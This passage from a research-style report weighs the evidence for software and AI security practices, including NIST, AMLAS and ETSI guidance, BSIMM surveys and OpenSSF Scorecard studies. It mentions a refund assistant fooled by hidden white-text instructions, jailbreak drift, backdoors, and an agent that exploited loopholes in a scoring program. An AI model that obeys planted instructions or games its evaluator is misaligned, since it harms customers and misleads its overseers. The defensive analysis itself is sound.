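After adjustment for size, industry and use of online services, the estimated fall was 4.7 points. If precautions had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero about 9% of the time, so the result does not meet the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

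The method also assumes that implementing the guide reduced incidents only through the precautions on the survey's list. This assumption is doubtful. Gandal and colleagues, who consider it reasonable, interpret implementation as a sign of vigilance, but vigilant staff may also be slower to click on a strange link, which a list of yes-or-no precautions cannot capture. Gandal and colleagues do acknowledge that some firms may have followed the guide because of an attack, but they calculate that this would make the true benefit larger than their estimate.

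Even with a perfect estimate, the firms would not have known which precautions to take, because companies tend to adopt practices together, a problem known as bundling. The firms had adopted 15 of the 20 precautions on average, and the study contains no conclusions about individual ones. If every company that reviews its designs also trains its developers, no statistical adjustment can separate the two effects. Researchers need some companies that do one without the other.

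### What each research design removes

Regression estimates how a practice and an outcome are related while holding other recorded factors constant. In the example with 2,000 companies, it would compare companies of similar size and correctly show that reviews halve the risk.

Matching achieves something similar by pairing each company that does reviews with one of about the same size, in the same industry, that does not. The researcher discards companies with no suitable partner, which makes it obvious when there is little to compare. If every large company did reviews, matching would produce no pairs of large companies, whereas a regression might still produce an estimate by assuming that size affects risk in some regular way.

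Regression and matching adjust only for the confounders that researchers measured, and researchers don't have data on some confounders, such as how conscientious the managers are. Neither method can rule out reverse causation unless the researcher knows that the practice came before the outcome.

A before-and-after comparison looks at the same company twice, so anything about the company that stays the same can't explain a difference between the two periods. But the comparison can make a useless practice look effective if the company adopts it just after a breach. If a company's risk of a breach is 2% every year, it has a 98% chance of no breach in the year after it starts doing reviews, even if the reviews are useless.

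Walden studied OpenSSL's code and activity with a more careful before-and-after comparison, called regression discontinuity. He fitted one line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after, then looked for a jump or a change of slope where they met. This allows for any steady trend already under way. He found that the deepest nesting in the code (conditions inside conditions) fell from 13 levels to 7 in February 2015, when the project reformatted all its code. The method cannot separate the effects of two changes that begin in the same month. Comparing OpenSSL with similar projects that made no changes would help to remove the effects of outside events common to all of them.

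Random assignment uses something like a coin toss to decide which companies adopt the practice. The toss is unrelated to a company's size, its past breaches or the diligence of its managers, so the two groups will be alike on average in everything except the practice. This removes reverse causation and confounding, including confounding by factors nobody thought to measure. It separates the effects of bundled practices only if the trial varies one practice at a time or randomizes each one separately.

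Random assignment does not remove detection bias. If the companies with the practice become better at noticing break-ins, they will report more of them. A good trial would also need outsiders to look equally hard for break-ins in both groups.

### How many companies a trial would need

None of the 18 studies in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* is a randomised trial. The arithmetic goes a long way towards explaining why.

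Suppose that 2% of companies suffer a breach each year and that a practice would cut this to 1%. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The number of companies needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

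where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two breach rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square brackets contain the variation due to chance, and the denominator is the square of the effect. This gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

The trial therefore needs about 4,600 companies, with 46 breaches expected in one group and 23 in the other. The official Israeli survey got 2,020 responses, and firms were legally required to answer it and only had to fill in a form. Researchers running a trial would have to persuade half the companies to change how they build software and the other half not to.

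Smaller effects need far larger trials. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 companies in each group. Rarer outcomes also need larger trials. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* quotes one insurer's figures on email systems, which give a baseline claim frequency of 0.12%. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 39,000 companies in each group. Among Israeli firms, 46% had to handle an attack, and detecting a halving of that rate would take just over 60 firms in each group. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to count frequent events, even when those events have little to do with losses.

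### A common record of practices and outcomes

When large trials are impractical, researchers can try to combine many small studies, but only if those studies record the same things. Patrick Morrison developed the Security Practices Evaluation Framework (SP-EF) for this purpose during his doctorate at North Carolina State University. He designed it for conventional software and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, applied it to open-source and industrial projects.

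*Developing a Security Practices Evaluation Framework* describes how SP-EF's list of practices was drawn from four existing lists, including the BSIMM. These lists overlapped and used different names for similar work. SP-EF groups their entries by the artifacts each practice creates or uses. The *SP-EF Measurement Guidebook* defines 13 practices, including security training, threat modelling (working out who might attack and how) and penetration testing.

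For each practice, a researcher records how often the team does it and what share of the team takes part. This is better than asking whether a company "does threat modelling", since a yes could mean a weekly meeting or a single document that the team has forgotten. The evidence comes partly from interviews and partly from keyword searches of emails, bug reports and code changes.

Under SP-EF, the researcher also records context, such as the programming language, the amount of code and the size of the team. The context includes the number of machines that run the software and the number of people whose details it holds. These indicate how much an attacker stands to gain, because criminals trade in hijacked machines and stolen identities. With records from enough projects, researchers could use these factors in regression and matching. The researcher also records when each practice was used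 and when each vulnerability was discovered and repaired, to check which came first.

The summary measures in *Developing a Security Practices Evaluation Framework* are less satisfactory. The paper treats a lower vulnerability density (the number of vulnerabilities found per thousand lines of code) as a sign of better security. If the two hypothetical teams had each written 100,000 lines, Team A would score 0.3 and Team B 0.2, so Team A would again look worse even though it is the safer team.

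Another measure, vulnerability removal effectiveness, is the share of all known vulnerabilities that the team found before release. If Team B finds 20 of the 100 flaws in its product before release and no outsider ever examines the product, the team scores 100% even though 80 flaws remain.

*Surveying Security Practice Adherence in Software Development* describes a trial of the practice measures in 11 security-focused open-source projects. Training was associated with greater use of the practices, but the relationship between use and perceived effectiveness varied by practice. The survey tested how to measure the use of practices and did not test whether they prevent security failures.

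### What machine learning adds

SP-EF's density measure divides the number of vulnerabilities by the number of lines of code. Neither count has an agreed equivalent for a language model. If the refund assistant obeys hidden instructions in white text, pale grey text and tiny text, a tester could report one vulnerability or three. Counting the model's parameters can't replace counting lines of code, because more parameters don't mean more places where a programmer could have made a mistake. Researchers routinely use attack success rates instead, but these depend on how success is judged and how many attempts are made.

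The system may also change during the study. A company that retrains its model every month will use twelve models in a one-year trial, and a data review in January covers only the January model's training data. Time to repair is also harder to define, because a later round of training could bring back a behaviour that an earlier round removed.

Attackers change their methods over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) tested detectors on ten months of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks that a baseline detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The data included only general-purpose attacks that fit in a single message, and other kinds may change faster or slower. Researchers who ignore this drift in a before-and-after study could blame an effective practice for a rise in successful attacks.

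Some security practices are easier to test experimentally on machine-learning models than on companies, which can't be copied and run twice. Engineers can train two models from the same starting point, vet the data for only one of them, and attack both with the same prompts. This comparison deals with confounding and reverse causation without recruiting thousands of companies, but it measures how models behave in a laboratory rather than how often companies lose money.

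## What frameworks recommend and what organisations report doing

The mail-order company's managers cannot wait for a trial with thousands of participants, so they will probably look up what experts recommend and ask what other companies do. Expert guidance can point out artifacts the managers had forgotten, and a survey can show that a practice is at least feasible. But experts can recommend a useless practice and companies can adopt it, so the managers also need to know whether anyone checked the results.

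### NIST's guidance for AI developers

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts NIST's general framework for secure software development to AI. It is written for companies that make models, companies that build software around models, and companies that buy the result. The mail-order company builds software around another firm's model, but it also fine-tuned that model, so it has some of a model maker's duties. Booth and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in writing who does which task, though a company that downloads a published model may never have spoken to its maker.

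The guidance covers obtaining data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software. It excludes deployment and operation. It contains 48 tasks, most of them carried over from the general framework with added notes on AI. Six are new:

- analyse training, testing and fine-tuning data for signs of poisoning or tampering before using it
- track where the data came from, and record which data has no known origin
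- include adversarial samples (inputs designed to fool the model) in training and testing
- protect the data from unauthorised access and changes
- protect the model's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts, in the same way
- monitor development environments continuously for suspicious activity

Booth and colleagues recommend storing model weights apart from the data and giving people only indirect access to them. They suggest measures such as encryption, digital signatures and machines with no network connection, in proportion to the risk, and ask companies to consider preventing all human access to weights. They extend the general framework's call for separate development environments to the environments where models are trained. They also recommend giving each component only the privileges it needs and watching for passwords stored in plain text.

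An October 2023 executive order instructed NIST to write the guidance. NIST drew on public comments, its own earlier publications, and a workshop it held in January 2024, where speakers and attendees suggested how to adapt existing practices. These are reasonable ways to find out what experienced people consider sensible, but Booth and colleagues do not report comparing failures between teams that did a recommended task and teams that skipped it.

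Booth and colleagues rate the priority of each of the 48 tasks, but the ratings don't narrow the choice much. They rate 21 tasks High, meaning critically important compared with other tasks, 22 Medium and 5 Low. They describe the guidance as a starting point, not a checklist, and expect companies to leave out whatever does not apply.

Some of the advice may also be impossible to carry out fully. One High-priority task is to scan all AI models for backdoors. In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues listed detecting backdoors planted through training data as an open problem, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. The mail-order company could run a scanner on its downloaded model and truthfully record the task as done. Measuring how many backdoors the scanner misses would require an experiment with deliberately planted ones.

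President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but NIST did not withdraw the guidance. In May 2026, NIST's web page for Booth and colleagues' work still listed July 2024 as the publication date.

### A safety method, a list of risks and a European standard

Engineers at the University of York had already published a more demanding scheme for safety. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

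1. defining the scope of the safety case
2. setting safety requirements
3. managing data
4. training the model
5. verifying it
6. deploying it

The stages contain 17 activities in total, each with specified inputs and outputs. The last activity in every stage is to write an argument for how far the evidence supports the safety claim, and under what assumptions.

In one of their examples, a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. When the car is 50 metres away, the system must identify people on or near the crossing and locate them correctly. Engineers cannot test a model against a requirement worded like that, so they turn it into a requirement on the boxes the model draws around people. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian.

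For the refund assistant, the equivalent starting point is that no customer can get a refund on someone else's order. The engineers then decide how much of this the model itself must guarantee. Hawkins and colleagues note that a conventional component can provide a backup, which reduces what is required of the machine-learning component. If the payment system checks who owns each order, it can block a refund on a stranger's order even if every invoice fools the model.

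AMLAS requires engineers to explain why their evidence supports their claim, which partly answers McDermid's objection that following a prescribed method is no evidence of a low failure rate. However, it was designed to address accidents, and mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, such as image classifiers. Hawkins and colleagues offered the method as guidance and did not compare systems built with and without it. They said planned case studies and future experiments would provide more complete examples.

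The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) lists 78 risks in a generic machine-learning system, but a team must still decide what to do about each one. More than a third of the risks concern data, as do four of NIST's six new tasks, so BIML and NIST broadly agree on where machine learning differs from other software. They differ somewhat on provenance. BIML calls controlling the provenance and integrity of data the most concrete step available today, while NIST rates tracking provenance only Medium. Neither provides data that could resolve this difference.

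The newest of these documents is *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), European standard EN 304 223 from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It sets out 13 principles that cover a system's life from design to disposal, and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, developers *shall* test everything they release, but *should* use independent security testers.

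ETSI first published the text as a technical specification in April 2025. According to CADE, national standards organisations formally reviewed and approved the later version, which ETSI announced on 15 January 2026. Those organisations had until 30 September 2026 to adopt or endorse it. This process gives the standard more authority but does not test whether it works.

### What they ask for, artifact by artifact

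The table compares the documents using the refund assistant's artifacts. N is the NIST guidance, A is AMLAS and E is the ETSI standard. A letter appears only where the document covers that kind of artifact fairly specifically, so ETSI's general requirement to keep an inventory of all assets does not count. The AMLAS marks are based on the names of its 17 activities. The table omits BIML's list because it is a list of risks.

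| Artifact | Document it | Review or test it | Protect it or limit access | Monitor or recheck it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | N, A, E | A | – | N |
| Design | N, E | N, E | – | N, E |
| Training and fine-tuning data | N, A, E | N, A, E | N, E | N |
| Verification set | N, A | N, A | N, E | N |
| Downloaded model | N, E | N, E | N, E | N, E |
| Fine-tuned model | N, A, E | N, A, E | N, E | N, E |
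| Verification result | N, A, E | – | – | N, E |
| Connecting code | N | N, A, E | N | N, E |
| System prompt | E | E | – | – |
| Tool permissions | – | E | E | E |
| Retrieval store | – | – | E | – |
| Evaluation environment | – | – | N | N |
| Running system and logs | A, E | N, A, E | E | N, E |

All three documents call for checks on the training data and tests of the finished model. The column on protection contains no A, as one would expect of a method designed for accidents rather than for intruders who alter the training data.

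Language-model assistants add four artifacts to the older lifecycle: the system prompt, tool permissions, retrieval store and evaluation environment. Each has marks from only one document.

ETSI requires that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and that someone assess the risk those permissions pose. Booth and colleagues cover tool permissions only indirectly. They advise companies to consider checking that a model does not make significant security decisions without a human involved, and some of their cross-references point to an outside list's entry on "excessive agency". But their least-privilege rules limit who can access the model and do not address the refund assistant's problem, which is the model's own access to other systems.

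Booth and colleagues include test environments among those that companies should separate, protect and monitor. ETSI requires dedicated environments for development and model tuning, kept separate by technical controls, but does not mention evaluation environments. Booth and colleagues also recommend storing reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, apart from the models and data. None of the documents specifically calls for attacking the scoring program to find loopholes like those the Berkeley agent exploited.

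ETSI addresses the system prompt mainly through record-keeping. Developers must keep an audit trail that covers prompts, and should log changes to system prompts. They must also manage any security risks from a new setting. ETSI gives the retrieval store very little attention. It limits the assistant's permissions on data sources, but no provision specifically covers who may add documents to the store.

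### Following the guidance at the mail-order company

If the company followed only the NIST guidance, its engineers would check the support tickets for planted phrases, including the tickets set aside for verification. They would look for passwords in plain text and might find the one in the system prompt. They would also model the threats to the design, and someone who had not worked on it would review it. A good reviewer might notice that the payment system trusts every request from the assistant, although no NIST task specifically mentions that fault.

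The refund function that accepts other customers' order numbers could easily go undetected under Booth and colleagues' guidance, because it depends on a setting in the deployed system and they excluded deployment and operation from their scope. ETSI's rule on permissions does apply to this setting. Under that rule, someone would have to explain why the assistant needs to refund other customers' orders, and it is hard to think of a good reason.

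A company that followed only the ETSI standard might still leave live payment credentials in its evaluation environment. Its engineers could keep development separate and then test against the real payment system.

The company would do well to use both documents, because reading them together takes perhaps a day and each points to a plausible and expensive fault that the other doesn't clearly cover. This is a good use of expert guidance because the engineers can check each suspected fault themselves. They can test whether the refund function accepts a stranger's order number, and they don't need to know how many other companies have prevented a theft this way.

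It is harder to treat agreement between the ETSI standard and the NIST guidance (Booth et al.) as confirmation that a practice works, because both draw on many of the same sources. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard to a UK government code of practice and to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. Someone who worked at that American agency co-wrote the NIST guidance. ETSI also cites NIST's risk framework and its classification of attacks, both of which the NIST guidance uses. If these shared sources overrate a practice, both documents probably will too.

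### Counting what companies do

In *The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, McGraw, Chess and Migues describe how they built the model from the software security programmes of nine companies, including Microsoft, Google and Wells Fargo. Starting in 2008, they listed an activity only if they had seen a company do it. The resulting list had 110 activities, only ten of which were present at all nine companies.

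McGraw and colleagues found that they could not read out the list and ask for a yes or no, because companies tended to claim more as the conversation went on. A company would first say that an activity sounded like a good idea, then that it had tried it once, and then that it had always done it. The interviewers therefore discussed the whole programme first and filled in the list themselves afterwards.

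Later assessments were more elaborate. *Infiltrating Security into Development* (Weir, Migues and colleagues) reports that each takes about a month of a consultant's time and includes around 20 interviews, some with people whose work the security rules affect. *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility* (Weir, Migues and Williams) reports that the assessors decide whether a company does each activity well enough to get credit, and compare their decisions with those for other companies. This is much better than a questionnaire, but the assessors still depend heavily on what people tell them.

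By April 2020, BSIMM assessors had carried out 322 assessments of 211 companies. The *BSIMM16 Report* (2026) covers 111 organisations and comes from Black Duck, the security company that now publishes the study.

The next table shows how common some activities have been. The figures for 30 companies come from *What Works in Software Security* by McGraw, Chess and Migues, the middle column from Weir and colleagues, and the last column from the fifteenth-edition scorecard in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*.

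| Activity | Second edition (30 companies) | Assessments, 2015–2020 | Fifteenth edition (121 companies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire outside penetration testers | 93% | 86% | 86% |
| Review a product's security features | 73% | 84% | 82% |
| Use automated tools in code review | 67% | 72% | 88% |
| Make code review compulsory for all projects | – | 35% | 62% |
| Review the design of high-risk applications | – | 29% | 46% |
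| Test with abuse cases | – | 1% | 5% |

Part of the change may come from different companies joining. But even in the fifteenth edition, only a minority of companies reviewed the design of high-risk products, and almost none tested with abuse cases, one of McGraw's original touchpoints.

### What the latest editions report about AI

The fifteenth edition was the first with a section on AI and machine learning. Black Duck reported that most participants had not yet defined the new opportunities for attack that AI created. It added an activity for setting standards for adopting new technologies. It also said that the use of abuse cases had more than doubled since the previous edition, and the scorecard shows 6 of 121 companies using them.

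In the sixteenth edition of its report, Black Duck (2026) calls AI the strongest force reshaping security priorities. It reports a 10% rise in teams using attack intelligence to track AI vulnerabilities, a 12% rise in the use of risk ranking to decide where LLM-generated code is safe to deploy, and a 10% rise in custom rules for catching faults in that code.

It is hard to tell how large these rises are because Black Duck's announcement gives only percentages. In the fifteenth edition, 24 of 121 companies, or just under 20%, used automated review tools with tailored rules. If the reported 10% rise is relative to that share, about 24 of the 111 companies in the new edition use them, the same number as before. If it means 10 percentage points, about 33 do.

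Two of the three figures concern AI-written code, which is ordinary software once it is saved to a file. None of them measures how many companies vet their training data, protect their weights or review what an assistant is allowed to do. Black Duck did not change the model's structure for this edition, and it describes leading companies as applying familiar controls to AI-enabled development. That may be sensible, but it means the mail-order company's managers can learn little from the published figures about how common their thirteen-artifact review would be.

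### Why a common practice may not be an effective one

The BSIMM data used by Weir and colleagues record each company's characteristics, assessment dates and the activities the assessors found, but not breaches, losses or vulnerabilities. Companies must have a software security group to take part, so the data include no companies without a programme for comparison. Even with breach counts added, the data could not show whether having a programme is better than having none.

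Companies adopt activities for many reasons besides effectiveness. Among the 30 companies in the second edition, 80% had identified the regulations that applied to them, which they would have had to do even if it prevented no break-ins. McGraw and colleagues offered three explanations for the popularity of automated code review, all consistent with the number of companies using it: vendors might be very good at selling the tools, companies might believe they can solve the problem by buying one, or code review might just be a good idea.

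Changes over time are no easier to interpret. Between assessments, compulsory code review was among the five activities companies most often took up and also among the five they most often dropped. Weir and colleagues think companies dropped it because developers were taking over responsibility from central security teams. That is plausible, but the figures are also consistent with the reviews having been a waste of time.

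Another problem, raised by a contributor to the Secure Coding mailing list, is that the BSIMM measures organisations rather than individual teams. A bank might get credit for design reviews even if the team that built its payment system never had one. If attackers then stole money through that system, the bank would look like a company where design reviews had failed.

McGraw and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They had hoped for a common measure of whether software security was improving, but found none that all nine original companies shared. Until one existed, they would count activities, assuming that these lead to more secure software. The participating companies were convinced that the activities had improved their security, and McGraw and colleagues saw no reason to doubt them. In the article on the second edition, they add that counting companies shows an activity's popularity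 "if nothing else", and that a common activity is not necessarily one to adopt.

Defenders of the BSIMM argue that a record of real practice still improves on advice from charismatic experts. An article on InformIT contrasts the BSIMM with "faith-based" approaches that tell companies what to do. This defence seems right, because a manager who learns that 46% of large companies review the design of high-risk applications can use that fact to answer a colleague who says that nobody has time for such reviews.

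This description is harder to justify as advice. Weir and colleagues identify 11 activities that at least 61% of the companies studied use, call them a "starter pack", and conclude that they are likely to be suitable first steps for others. They reason that these companies are large, attractive to attackers and often early adopters of security practices, so their choices are probably worth copying. This argument deserves some weight, since a bank that loses money to thieves has a strong reason to look for better practices. But neither the bank nor a researcher can see what would have happened without the bank's security reviews, and a practice that suits a company with 800 developers may not suit one with six.

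In its datasheet, Black Duck calls the BSIMM a "what works" report made up of proven activities, and in its article on the sixteenth edition it promises a focus on what is "proven to work". The data show only which activities companies perform. Black Duck also claims in the article that every activity is included because multiple organisations perform it, but the fifteenth edition's scorecard shows no companies performing two of the activities and only one company performing each of two others.

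### Surveys of people who work with AI

Most surveys specifically about machine learning have been small. Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), and those at 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The findings are useful as history, but they predate language-model assistants and are not good evidence of the industry's present state.

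Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023) and found that the number of defences a company used depended on its exposure to threats or how likely it thought it was to be targeted. Comparing defended and undefended companies could therefore mislead in the same way as the Israeli data.

"*Have heard of it*", a study of practitioners and secure-development frameworks, drew on 37 survey responses and 8 interviews. With 37 responses, a finding of 50% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, even if the respondents had been a random sample. Interviews can show why a team ignores a framework, which is often more useful than a percentage, but eight are too few to estimate how many teams do.

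The newest surveys are larger, though their respondents are mostly executives and security staff. Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) surveyed 300 senior executives at organisations with at least 3,000 employees, so its random margin of error is under 6 percentage points. But the average respondent finished in about eight minutes, whereas a BSIMM assessment takes a month of a consultant's time. An executive can truthfully report that their organisation tests its AI systems without knowing which systems the testers attacked or what they found. Pentera sells security testing, so it has a commercial interest in the answers.

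The security company Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 security leaders, IT administrators and practitioners for its 2026 report. Its summary, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, describes enormous progress in understanding AI and in confidence in AI-based defences, but less conclusive findings on governance. Confidence is a poor measure of security outcomes because people can be very confident when they have not noticed a break-in.

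Data collected from running systems avoid the bias that arises when organisations give flattering answers about themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance also published findings that the security company Orca gathered from more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Among those that deploy AI software packages, 81% had at least one with a known vulnerability. Of the alerts about AI vulnerabilities with an available fix, 99.9% remained unpatched.

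That last figure may partly reflect how Orca counts. If an alert disappears from the data once someone installs the fix, nearly all the remaining alerts will be unpatched, even at a company that patches promptly. The sample also consists of organisations that Orca's platform monitors, and most known vulnerabilities are never exploited. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, many companies that have a policy on updating software are not applying it to their AI packages. An eight-minute survey could easily record all of them as having the practice.

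## Observational studies linking practices to vulnerabilities and breaches

Researchers can study security practices without asking companies about them, by looking for traces in public code or scanning a firm's network from outside. They then compare what they find with vulnerabilities, break-ins or insurance claims. These studies cover thousands of projects and firms, far more than anyone could recruit for a trial. But the projects and firms chose their own practices, so the comparisons are open to confounding and detection bias. The studies below also measured ordinary software and company networks, so applying their findings to machine learning is an extrapolation.

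### Scoring open-source packages

The OpenSSF Scorecard is an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It examines a project's GitHub repository, which holds its code and change history, and scores each of up to 18 security practices from 0 to 10. It then calculates a weighted average of the scores, with a weight of 10 for practices it rates critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low.

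Scorecard's checks are fairly crude. It checks for a security policy by looking for a file named SECURITY.md. It checks for code review by looking at whether the project's settings require a reviewer or, failing that, whether someone other than the author approved or merged the latest changes. A project whose reviewers approve changes without reading them can therefore earn the same score as one whose reviewers read them carefully.

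Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared Scorecard results with reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages from npm and PyPI. Each extra point on the average score was associated with 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities, about a fifth of the average of 2.4 per package. This correlation does not show that adopting the practices makes a package less secure.

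However, the average score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts. Zahan and colleagues also built four models to predict the counts from the individual practices. The best explained 12% of the variation, and the worst did slightly worse than guessing the same number for every package.

The way Zahan and colleagues chose packages is a serious problem. They started with about 959,000 packages and kept only the roughly one in 400 with at least one vulnerability in two public databases. The sample therefore excluded any package that good practices had kept free of reported vulnerabilities.

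Popularity probably matters too. The packages averaged 72 million downloads, and a widely used package attracts more people looking for faults and may also attract contributors with time to set up a review process. Zahan and colleagues suggested popularity as an explanation but did not adjust for it. They also compared practices at a single moment with vulnerabilities from a package's entire life. A project that introduced code review because it had already had many vulnerabilities would appear in the data as having both.

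Zahan and colleagues nevertheless recommend four practices as the most important for reducing vulnerabilities: active maintenance, code review, a security policy and branch protection (settings that stop people from changing the main copy of the code without meeting certain conditions). This advice does not follow from their results. The models ranked practices by how much they helped to predict the number of vulnerabilities, and a practice can be a good predictor because it is associated with more vulnerabilities.

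### Why a larger study found the opposite

Two members of the same research group, Zahan and Williams (2025), studied the question again with far more data in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*. Across 146,951 npm repositories, they found that higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but they had also changed almost everything else about the comparison.

| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
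|---|---|---|
| Sample | 2,422 npm and PyPI packages | 146,951 npm repositories |
| Packages with no vulnerabilities | Left out | Included |
| What counts | Every vulnerability reported in the package | Vulnerabilities still open, in the project or its dependencies |
| Adjustments | None | Age, size, contributions, downloads and number of direct dependencies |
| One extra point on the average score | 0.5 more vulnerabilities | Fewer vulnerabilities |

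Dependencies are other packages that a package needs to work. Because so many things changed at once, we cannot tell from the two studies how much each change contributed. The new outcome measure alone could have reversed the result. Suppose a popular package has had ten reported vulnerabilities, all fixed, while a neglected package has had one that was never fixed. The popular package looks worse on the old measure (ten to one) but better on the new one (zero to one).

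Counting open vulnerabilities reduces detection bias, since a team that finds and fixes a flaw no longer scores worse for having found it. But this measure reflects upkeep more than careful design or review. A package with no mistakes in its own code can have dozens of open vulnerabilities because its developers have not updated a dependency. The average repository had 16.4 open vulnerabilities, but half had no more than one.

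Zahan and Williams also matched repositories that scored above the median with similar ones that scored below it, and the higher-scoring group still had fewer open vulnerabilities.

### A score that includes its own outcome

One of Scorecard's 18 checks, Vulnerabilities, gives a repository 10 if it has no open vulnerabilities, 9 if it has one, and 0 if it has more than nine. Zahan and Williams got their vulnerability counts by converting these scores back into numbers. They left the check out when they analysed practices one by one, but they describe the average score as covering all 18 checks and do not mention removing it. If it stayed in, the average score they used to predict vulnerability counts was partly based on those same counts.

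Scorecard's weights show roughly how large this effect is. For a typical repository in the study, ten checks returned a result, and their weights add up to 57.5. The Vulnerabilities check has a weight of 7.5, or 13% of the total. Two repositories with identical practices, one with no open vulnerabilities and the other with ten, would therefore differ by about 1.3 points. That gap is large because about 90% of the repositories scored 3.6 or less.

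Matching repositories on size and age can't solve this problem, because the score includes a check for vulnerabilities, so repositories without any are more likely to land in the high-scoring group. Anyone with the data could fix this by recalculating the average without that check and seeing how much of the relationship remains.

The results for individual practices avoid this circularity. After matching, active maintenance, branch protection and pinned dependencies (fixing the exact version of each package) were all associated with fewer open vulnerabilities. Having a licence file, which sets out the legal terms for using the code, was also associated with fewer open vulnerabilities.

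A licence is unlikely to prevent or repair a vulnerability. More likely, people who remember to add one are also conscientious in other ways, and adjusting for size, age and popularity did not remove this difference. If so, the same difference could explain some or all of the apparent benefit of branch protection, and it could affect the other results too.

### Reading the coefficient

Zahan and Williams report a coefficient of −1.4 for the average score and interpret it as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities per point. This seems to be a mistake. They used a model with a log link, which means that it predicts the logarithm of the expected count:

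log(expected vulnerabilities) = *a* − 1.4 × score + (terms for the other factors).

Adding one point to the score subtracts 1.4 from the logarithm, which multiplies the expected count by e^−1.4, or about 0.25. A repository with 16 expected vulnerabilities would go down to 4, whereas on Zahan and Williams's reading it would go down to 14.6. (The model also allows for a group of repositories that have no vulnerabilities for separate reasons, and the ratio applies to the rest.)

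The correct reading makes the effect larger but harder to believe. Three extra points would multiply the expected count by about 0.015, a fall of more than 98%, and no plausible combination of review settings and policy files would reduce it that much. Much of the apparent effect probably comes from the circular score and unmeasured differences between teams.

The matched comparison is similarly ambiguous. It gives an effect of −1.9. If this means 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities from an average of 16.4, it is a fall of about 12%. However, Zahan and Williams had earlier converted the counts to logarithms, and on that scale −1.9 would be a fall of about 85%. They do not state which scale applies. The study is therefore some evidence about the direction of the relationship, but the mail-order company should not use it to estimate how much a higher score would improve security.

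### Slower repairs, and more vulnerabilities with code review

Zahan and Williams also measured how long packages kept using a vulnerable dependency after a fixed version came out. The average was 1,085 days, almost three years. They could measure this for only about 22,000 packages, because the dependencies of the rest had no reported vulnerabilities or only unpatched ones.

In the regression, each extra point on the score was associated with a delay about 10% shorter, but in the matched comparison, the higher-scoring packages took 74.7 days longer. Zahan and Williams then split the sample and found faster repairs among high-scoring packages that were large, new or popular, and slower repairs among those that were small, old or little used. They suggest that security practices may be a burden for small teams.

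That is possible, but the delay is averaged over a package's lifetime, whereas the score describes its practices on one day. A team that neglected its dependencies for six years and improved its practices last month would have a good score and a long average delay. Zahan and Williams criticised the 2022 study for this kind of mismatch. They corrected it for open vulnerabilities, but it remains in their measure of repair time.

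Code review had the most awkward results. After matching, projects that used it had more open vulnerabilities, updated their dependencies more slowly and took longer to replace vulnerable ones. Zahan and Williams suggest that the vulnerability count is higher because reviewers detect more. This explanation is weaker than for the 2022 study, because the new count includes flaws in dependencies, which are mostly other people's code. It also doesn't explain the slower updates.

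Another possible explanation is that code review is more common in projects with many contributors, whose dependencies may be more complicated than the adjustments accounted for. Compulsory review might also delay every change, including those that install fixes. The data cannot separate these explanations, so they do not show whether code review is harmful or useful.

For the refund assistant, these results apply most directly to the connecting code, which may well use packages like those in the study. A developer can reasonably prefer packages that somebody still maintains. Scorecard has no check for how a project vetted its training data or protected its model weights. Its nearest check looks for executable files that reviewers cannot read, and a downloaded model is similarly hard to review.

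A similar scorecard for published models would have the same problem with popularity. A model that thousands of people have tried to jailbreak will have more known weaknesses than an obscure one that nobody has attacked, even if the popular model's makers took much more care.

### Insurance claims and break-ins

Even a perfect count of vulnerabilities would not show whether anyone lost money. The 18 studies reviewed in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* come closer, because their outcomes include compromised accounts, ransomware attacks and insurance claims. Eleven came from industry and seven from universities. Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour, who wrote the review, both list an affiliation with Coalition, an insurer that produced one of the studies.

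Their review ranks reducing the attack surface first and patching quickly second. The attack surface is everything an outsider can reach and try to exploit, such as a forgotten server or an open network port. The table lists some of the main commercial findings, as the review reports them.

| Producer | Finding | Whose data |
|---|---|---|
| Marsh, an insurance broker | Firms that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim | Firms whose questionnaire answers Marsh could link to claims |
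| Coalition, an insurer | Firms with software its maker no longer supports were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim | Policyholders |
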